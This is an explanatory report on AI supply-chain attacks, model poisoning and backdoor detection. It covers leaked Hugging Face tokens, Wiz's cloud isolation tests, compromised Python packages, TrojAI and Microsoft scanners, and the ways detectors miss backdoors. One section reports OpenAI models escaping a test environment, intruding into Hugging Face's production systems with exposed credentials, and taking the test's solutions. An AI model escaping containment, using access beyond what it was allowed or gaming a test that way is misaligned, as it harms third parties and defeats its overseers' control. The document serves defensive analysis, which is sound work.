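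An attacker with a token like those Lasso found could have put an edited model at EleutherAI's real address, without the misspelling that users could have noticed with PoisonGPT. A hash published on the same page would not have helped, because the attacker could have changed the hash too. Only people who had recorded the earlier file's hash could have detected the switch.

Lasso changed no models. It told the affected organisations and Hugging Face, and many of the owners quickly cancelled their tokens. Lasso showed on live systems that the access existed, but not whether a criminal had found the same tokens first. A new version of a famous model would, however, have left a visible entry in the repository's history.

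Microsoft had made a similar mistake. In 2023 the cloud-security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had shared image-recognition models through a link that also exposed 38 terabytes of internal data. The link let visitors overwrite files, so an attacker could have replaced the models that other people were downloading. It had been public since 2020. Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it and said that no customer data had been exposed. Neither company reported an altered model.

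### Wiz's tests at Hugging Face and SAP

A company that runs models for many customers must isolate those customers from one another, even when one uploads hostile code. Wiz tested this isolation at two companies and described the results in 2024.

Wiz uploaded a malicious model of its own to a Hugging Face service that runs models for users. From there it reached parts of the shared system where it could have gained access to other customers' models. In a separate test, Wiz found it could have overwritten software images, the packaged programs from which Hugging Face starts users' applications. Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses before Wiz published its findings.

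The other company was SAP, a German maker of business software whose AI Core service lets customers train and run models. Wiz started with an ordinary customer's permissions and obtained administrator rights over the cluster of machines that ran the service. It could see other customers' training data and code, and their credentials for other cloud providers. It could also have altered software images that SAP's systems used. Wiz reported the problems in January 2024, and SAP had fixed them by May. SAP said no customer data had been compromised.

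An attacker in Wiz's position could have changed a customer's training data or replaced a finished model with a poisoned one. Banerjee calls the second method a model swap and warns that no check on the training data can catch it, because the attacker trains the substitute elsewhere. Wiz did neither. Both tests were live demonstrations, and they show that an attacker can move from one access tier to another. Someone who starts with only permission to upload a model may end up controlling other people's models.

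### AI agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder got much further into Hugging Face than Wiz had. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of the company's production infrastructure (the computers that run the live site) and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were.

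Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible for the intrusion. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could exploit software flaws, with some of both models' usual refusals reduced. The models got out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test solutions, and took them from its production database. OpenAI later said that the models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services during the intrusion.

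Hugging Face then published a fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Schneier (2026) quotes it in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents reached | What Hugging Face found |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' datasets | Five, apparently connected with the test | The agents accessed their contents |
| Other customer records | Operational data about searches of datasets | The agents read them |
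| Hosted models | No known access to customers' models | No evidence of tampering |
| Hugging Face's own source code | A small set of repositories, with permission to make changes | No unauthorised change released to users |

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach warns against treating accessing, altering and releasing source code as the same thing. The agents had permission to alter some of Hugging Face's code. An attacker with that permission could have tried to add malicious code to software that people use to download and run models. Hugging Face checked its published packages and software images and found them clean.

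On the public evidence, the agents altered no hosted models or customer datasets. They did create their own datasets to carry information out. The finding about hosted models comes from Hugging Face, which has an interest in reassuring its users, but it had logs of the agents' actions and outside specialists were helping it investigate. Users can make a limited check by comparing a model's current hash with one they recorded before 9 July.

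The incident doesn't fit easily into the three grades of evidence. It was a real intrusion into a system in use, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had planned it as a demonstration, but no person is known to have wanted it. OpenAI attributes the intrusion to the models' focus on solving the test, which would also explain why they left other people's models alone. Agents with the same access and a different goal might have had a reason to change those models.

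### Three compromised software packages

Companies install much of the software that trains and runs their models from public collections such as PyPI, the main one for Python. An attacker who gets a malicious version of a package into one can run code inside many companies at once. The table lists three cases involving AI software.

| Package | When people could install it | Downloads of malicious versions | What the added code did |
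|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | 25 to 30 December 2022 | More than 2,300 | Collected system details, login keys and files from the user's home folder |
| Ultralytics | About 12 hours and 1 hour for two releases on 4 and 5 December 2024; two more on 7 December | No reliable count | Mined cryptocurrency |
| LiteLLM | About 46 minutes on 24 March 2026 | About 47,000 | Stole passwords, cloud keys and other credentials |

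PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions it releases every day, used a component called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package index. Somebody registered a malicious package under the same name on PyPI, and the standard installer downloaded it instead of the real one. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected. The malicious program ran only if the user's code loaded the package, so there were probably fewer victims than downloads.

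A message on the server that received the stolen data described the operation as security research, and its author later apologised and said that he had deleted the data. A harmless test could have recorded only the computer's name, but this operation took private login keys, so it is hard to accept as an ordinary demonstration, whatever its author intended.

The fake component only copied files and sent them away. But the genuine one helps produce the programs that a graphics processor runs during training, so a malicious substitute could have interfered with the calculations, much as Tian's colleagues say he did.

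Ultralytics makes a popular library for training and running YOLO models, which find objects in pictures. In December 2024 an attacker broke into the automated process that builds its releases and added a cryptocurrency miner to the finished package, leaving the public source code clean. The project removed the package and published a replacement, but the same compromised process had infected that too. The attacker probably published the 7 December releases using a key that had been stolen earlier and that the project had not revoked.

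The library also downloads pretrained weights for its users. No report describes altered weights, but the attacker could have pointed the library to some, for example a model that fails to detect people wearing a certain pattern. Such a change would have been harder to notice than the miner, which slowed down the computers it ran on.

LiteLLM passes requests from a company's programs to language models from many providers, so it often holds the API keys for all of them. A criminal group called TeamPCP obtained the project's publishing credentials after compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used, and released two malicious versions of LiteLLM. By one estimate, 500,000 credentials were at risk. The malware was discovered because a programming mistake in it made one user's computer run out of memory. Without that mistake, the malicious versions might have stayed up much longer.

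Because LiteLLM sits between users and models, the attackers could have rewritten questions and answers in transit. To users, this would have looked like a change in the model. The attackers could also have used stolen keys to reach datasets or weights. Mercor, which hires specialists to produce training data for AI developers, said it was affected. The incident exposed data, but there is no public evidence that anyone altered the data Mercor's customers used to train their models.

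Attackers used all three packages, and the machines hijacked in the ShadowRay case, to steal data or mine cryptocurrency. Short exposure favours these uses because a program can copy a password in seconds, whereas an attacker poisoning a model through its training software has to stay unnoticed until training finishes, or return later with stolen keys.

The investigations mostly looked for stolen credentials and malware. PyTorch told users to remove the fake component, and LiteLLM told them to replace their keys. Neither step would repair a model altered in the meantime. Banerjee recommends a signed record of how each model was trained and on what data, with hashes at every stage. If the record also listed software versions, a developer could find the models trained with a compromised package and test or retrain them.

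## How academic threat models compare with the record

Papers on backdoors usually assume an attacker who can already change the training data or the model. Most of the real attackers described so far had less access. Those with more access, such as the criminals who compromised AI software packages, used it to steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency.

### The attacker in a typical backdoor paper

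A security paper's threat model states its assumptions about what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared the threat models of six well-studied attacks with the answers of 271 people who work on AI systems. In a typical backdoor paper, the attacker knows the training data, changes some examples, and later shows the trigger to the finished model. Some attacks also require control of the labels or knowledge of the weights. In 12 of the 32 backdoor papers they considered, the victim fine-tunes an outside model.

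The figures for how much data the attacker changes come from the earlier survey by Cinà and colleagues, which dealt mainly with image models. The attacker changed 10% to 30% of the training data in 20 of the 32 backdoor papers, and less than 10% in the other 12. The share was higher in papers on poisoning that lowers a model's general accuracy, at 10% to 30% in 13 of 16 papers and more than 30% in the other three.

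Researchers can easily poison 10% of a 50,000-image dataset in a laboratory, because that is only 5,000 images. For the largest model in the 250-document study, 10% of the training text would be 26 billion tokens, about 62,000 times the amount of poisoned text that worked.

Research on language models often assumes smaller shares. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, reviews several examples.

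| Where the poison goes | Share poisoned | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences between answers, used to train a reward model | About 5% | A trigger that switches off safety training, in models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| The same kind of preferences, used to train the model directly | 0.5% | Harmful behaviour, particularly with a trigger |
| Pre-training text | 0.1% | Three of four planted behaviours survived later training |
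| Pre-training text, to make the model unusable | 0.001% | The behaviour survived later training |

These shares are more plausible, but the researchers still poisoned the data themselves. Someone who wanted to falsify 5% of a company's preference data would probably need to work for the company or the contractor that collects it.

### What access companies say they allow

In a survey that Grosse and colleagues ran from April to July 2023, 6.6% of participants said that outsiders could access their training data, while 71.6% said that nobody outside could. A backdoor attacker also needs to present the trigger to the finished model, and 4.7% of participants, about 13 people, allowed outside access at both stages.

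An attacker can also reach a company's data indirectly, through any public sources it came from. Among participants who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% got more than half of their data from public sources. A public share of 10% to 30%, the range most papers study, was the least common in practice.

Grosse and colleagues treat the share of public data as the share an attacker could alter, which is a generous upper limit. A company might take half of its data from the web, but an attacker who owns a few websites controls only a tiny part of that half. The gap between the papers and practice is therefore probably wider than the survey suggests.

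The survey gives good support to the academic assumption that companies build on outside models. In it, 48.1% of participants said they fine-tuned models made by somebody else, and only 24.3% said they used no outside models. An attacker who publishes a backdoored model doesn't need access to a company's data, so publishing one is the survey's most realistic route to a backdoor.

The sample is limited because Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through social media, personal contacts and online groups, and about three quarters worked for companies based in North America or Europe. The researchers also excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. The results therefore describe companies that build or adapt their own models, and provide little evidence about the few large developers that copy text from the whole web.

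### What practitioners fear and experience

Grosse and colleagues note that earlier research had found cases of poisoning in practice but had not established how many organisations were vulnerable to it. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) approached the question by describing specific attacks to practitioners and asking whether each was relevant to their work, and why. It sorted the answers into categories including having encountered the threat, considering another threat more likely, and believing that somebody else was responsible for security.

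The researchers also needed categories for people who misunderstood an attack or confused it with another one, which is a good reason to be careful with self-reported poisoning. Engineers may report bad labels in a dataset as poisoning without knowing whether anyone put them there on purpose, and will probably not report a working backdoor in their model.

Many academic attacks use gradients to find the smallest change to an input that makes a model fail. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would change the model's output, and computing it usually requires either detailed knowledge of the model or a good substitute model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do. They argue that real attackers use simpler tactics and aim at the whole system around a model.

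In slides about the study, Apruzzese says the team searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident involving such calculations. This is weak evidence, because a journalist who reports that a filter failed can rarely tell how the attacker prepared the input. The team therefore also asked a security company for data from a working phishing detector, which was uncertain about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of 100 phishing pages that they describe as evasive.

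"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" is mainly about evading trained models, so it doesn't measure how often attackers poison them. But it helps explain the record on poisoning, since the spammers who marked spam as "not spam" in Gmail didn't need to compute gradients either.

### The record at each access tier

The table sets the usual academic assumption beside the best-documented cases from outside the laboratory.

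| Access tier | Usual academic assumption | Best observed attack | Best demonstration | Was learned behaviour changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | The attacker supplies about 1% or more of the training examples | Crafted files sent to antivirus companies in 2013 | Kaspersky Lab's test with harmless files in 2010 | The 2013 files produced false malware signatures, but nobody has shown that a trained model changed |
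| Web content | The attacker's pages are certain to enter the training data | The Pravda network | The purchase of expired domains behind image datasets | Only in the laboratory |
| Supplied dataset | The developer trains on the attacker's records without removing them | None documented | A poisoned code dataset that stayed on Hugging Face for six months | Not shown |
| Published model | The victim adopts a backdoored model and fine-tunes it | Malware in model files, and the template triggers of November 2026 | PoisonGPT | Yes in PoisonGPT, but not shown in any observed attack |
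| Training and distribution pipeline | The attacker controls the labels, the code or the whole training run | An intern's sabotage of training at ByteDance | Wiz's access to other customers' systems at Hugging Face and SAP | Former colleagues allege altered weights at ByteDance, but no backdoor |

The observed attacks worked best against systems that react quickly to a small amount of input, such as automatic signature generators and chatbots with web search. Models trained on billions of words are much harder to attack.

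In the published-model tier, nobody has publicly identified a hostile backdoor in a model's weights. This is the hardest tier to explain, because nearly half of the companies surveyed fine-tune other people's models, and criminals already upload models to Hugging Face.

### TrojAI's search for hidden triggers

The most thorough public effort to detect such backdoors was TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. NIST and its partners produced large sets of clean and backdoored models, and competing teams wrote programs to tell them apart. NIST then ran each program on models the team had never seen. The first rounds tested detection on image classifiers, and later rounds extended to large language models in 2024.

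In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that most publicly known cases were academic demonstrations or fairly simple poisoning attempts. They also used TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. They wrote that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild" but warned against treating this as a guarantee of safety.

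The finding about repositories concerns coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, so it doesn't rule out individuals uploading backdoored models that few people use. On its own, it also can't be used to estimate how common backdoors are, because it doesn't include the number of models the teams scanned or the number of backdoors their detectors would have missed.

None of the later cases described in earlier sections contradicts the finding, including the template triggers of November 2026.

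### How well the detectors worked

TrojAI's teams settled on two main methods. One, weight analysis, starts by computing statistics on a model's weights, such as their average, their spread and the largest values in each layer. A classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored then uses those statistics to flag suspicious models. This method is fast because it doesn't require running the model being tested, but it becomes less accurate as models grow and a backdoor's effect on the statistics shrinks.

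To check an image classifier for a backdoor, trigger inversion searches for a small patch that makes the model give many different pictures the same wrong label. It starts with a random patch and adjusts it step by step to make the wrong label more likely. If a very small patch is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

The programme measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table compares one team's weight-analysis detector with the best result the report lists for trigger inversion.

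| What the tested models did | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Found objects in pictures (2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Detected malware in Android apps (2023) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detected hostile network traffic (2024) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Generated text, as large language models (2024) | Not listed | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models depends on the kind of backdoor in the test. One of the winning detectors, BAIT, searches for the attacker's planted reply rather than the trigger. It tries each token in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model continues with the same words, and with unusual confidence, after many unrelated prompts. Across 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods.

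The backdoors in those tests made a model produce a fixed sentence. An attacker who wanted insecure code would not need a fixed sentence, because the model could write the same flaw in many different ways, and BAIT would then have no single reply to find.

Detectors can also do worse when triggers are unreliable. The models in the official language-model round had triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators also tried the four detectors that had perfect scores on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was roughly at the level of guessing. An attacker might accept a less reliable trigger if many people used the model. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, less reliable triggers had little effect on detection, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05.

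Detectors also tended to work best on the round they were built for. In the early image rounds, some did well on models from their own round and poorly on models from another, though one team's detectors became more general over time. Models on a public hub vary far more than those in a single TrojAI round, so a detector would probably score worse there than the table shows.

Clean models also cause false alarms. They can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may flag a shortcut as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues designed patches to exploit such weaknesses in clean traffic-sign models and found that the patches were usually less reliable than planted triggers.

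They conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". That is hard to reconcile with a perfect score in the language-model round, unless the backdoors in that round were much easier to find than those a capable attacker would plant. The programme also did not evaluate reasoning models, agents, or models with more than about seven billion parameters.

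### Microsoft's three signatures

In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that checks language models for three signatures of a backdoor. The scanner needs no training on known backdoors.

The first is a change in the model's behaviour when the trigger appears. Language models use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier token should affect the next one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt. This produces two separate triangles in a plot of attention. The trigger also makes the output much more predictable, which Microsoft measures by its entropy:

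H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one token's probability to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, H falls to about 0.24 bits.

The second sign is that backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples especially well. When the researchers prompted a model with only the markers that its chat template puts around messages, it often produced fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.

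Third, a trigger usually works even when part of it is missing. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough. A scanner therefore doesn't have to guess the whole phrase.

The scanner combines these signs in three steps. It gets the model to repeat memorised text, selects phrases that stand out, and scores each one by how strongly it produces the signs of a trigger. It then produces a ranked list of possible triggers for a person to check. The scanner only runs the model, without calculating gradients, so it needs fairly little compute.

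Microsoft tested its backdoor scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with backdoors its researchers had added. The company says the scanner is effective and has a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no figures. The announcement also doesn't mention finding a hostile backdoor in a public model, so the tests show how the scanner performs on Microsoft's own backdoors but provide little evidence of how many exist elsewhere.

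The scanner's limits resemble TrojAI's. It works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and less well when the output varies, as with insecure code. It may miss triggers that a model's maker adds as a fingerprint to identify copies. It also needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model they can reach only through a company's servers.

### Two explanations for the missing backdoors

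One explanation is that attackers can get what they want more easily and sooner through other means, such as false reports and malware in model files, than through a backdoor in the weights. The November 2026 uploads support this explanation well, because the uploaders had working models whose weights they could have altered but, as far as anyone knows, they edited the templates instead.

Fine-tuning and AI agents have made backdoors cheap to make, so cost no longer explains much about why attackers might avoid them. The hard part is profiting from a backdoor afterwards. This gives criminals more reason to avoid backdoors than it gives an intelligence service, which might wait years for one model to reach the right office.

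The other explanation is that backdoors exist but nobody has noticed them, because backdoored models pass ordinary tests. Few people scan weights for backdoors, and outsiders can't scan the weights of closed models at all. A company that found a backdoor in its own product might also fix it quietly. The known cases are therefore biased toward malware, since scanners check new uploads for it automatically.

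This second explanation is hard to test because it predicts the same lack of public reports whether there are five hidden backdoors or five thousand. It becomes less convincing as the supposed number grows, though. An attacker has to use a backdoor to benefit from it, and an agent that sends passwords to a stranger leaves traces in network logs. Thousands of such attacks would probably have led to at least one public investigation, although a few carefully chosen ones might not have.

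The evidence favours the first explanation when the attackers are criminals who want quick money from public hubs, but there is very little evidence either way about patient attackers with inside access.

### How much a clean scan should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, makes the value of a scan easier to judge. Suppose a user thinks that a downloaded model has a probability p of containing a backdoor. The scanner detects a share d of backdoored models and wrongly flags a share f of clean ones. If the scan finds nothing, the probability becomes

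p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If the prior probability of a backdoor is p = 1% and the scanner's false-positive rate is f = 5%, a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor to about 0.1% when the scanner detects 90% of backdoors. The probability falls only to about 0.5% with a 50% detection rate, and to about 0.9% with a 10% detection rate.

The same reasoning applies to a whole hub. Suppose the share of models with a hostile backdoor is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Somebody scans 10,000 randomly chosen models, investigates every alarm and finds no real backdoor. If the true rate is r and the scan detects a backdoor with probability d, the chance of this result is (1 − rd)^10,000.

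| Detection rate | Chance of finding none if 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor | Chance of finding none if 1 in 100,000 does | Revised probability of the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 95% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 37% | 99% | 27% |
| 1% | 90% | 99.9% | 48% |

The clean result almost rules out the higher rate if the detector finds half of all backdoors, but if it finds only 1%, the probability of the higher rate stays close to its starting value of 50%. Even the better detector can't show that there are no backdoors, because it would usually find nothing at the lower rate too.

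A detector's usefulness depends on how often it finds the backdoors attackers would really plant. TrojAI and Microsoft tested their detectors on backdoors made by researchers, but an attacker can read about those detectors and choose a design they miss. A detector might therefore find 90% of the backdoors in a competition and 10% of those on a public hub.

False alarms also help explain why few people look for backdoors. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, then ten in a set of 10,000 do. A scanner that detects 90% of backdoored models would find nine of them, but with a false-positive rate of 5% it would also flag about 500 clean models. Somebody would have to investigate every flagged model to find those nine.
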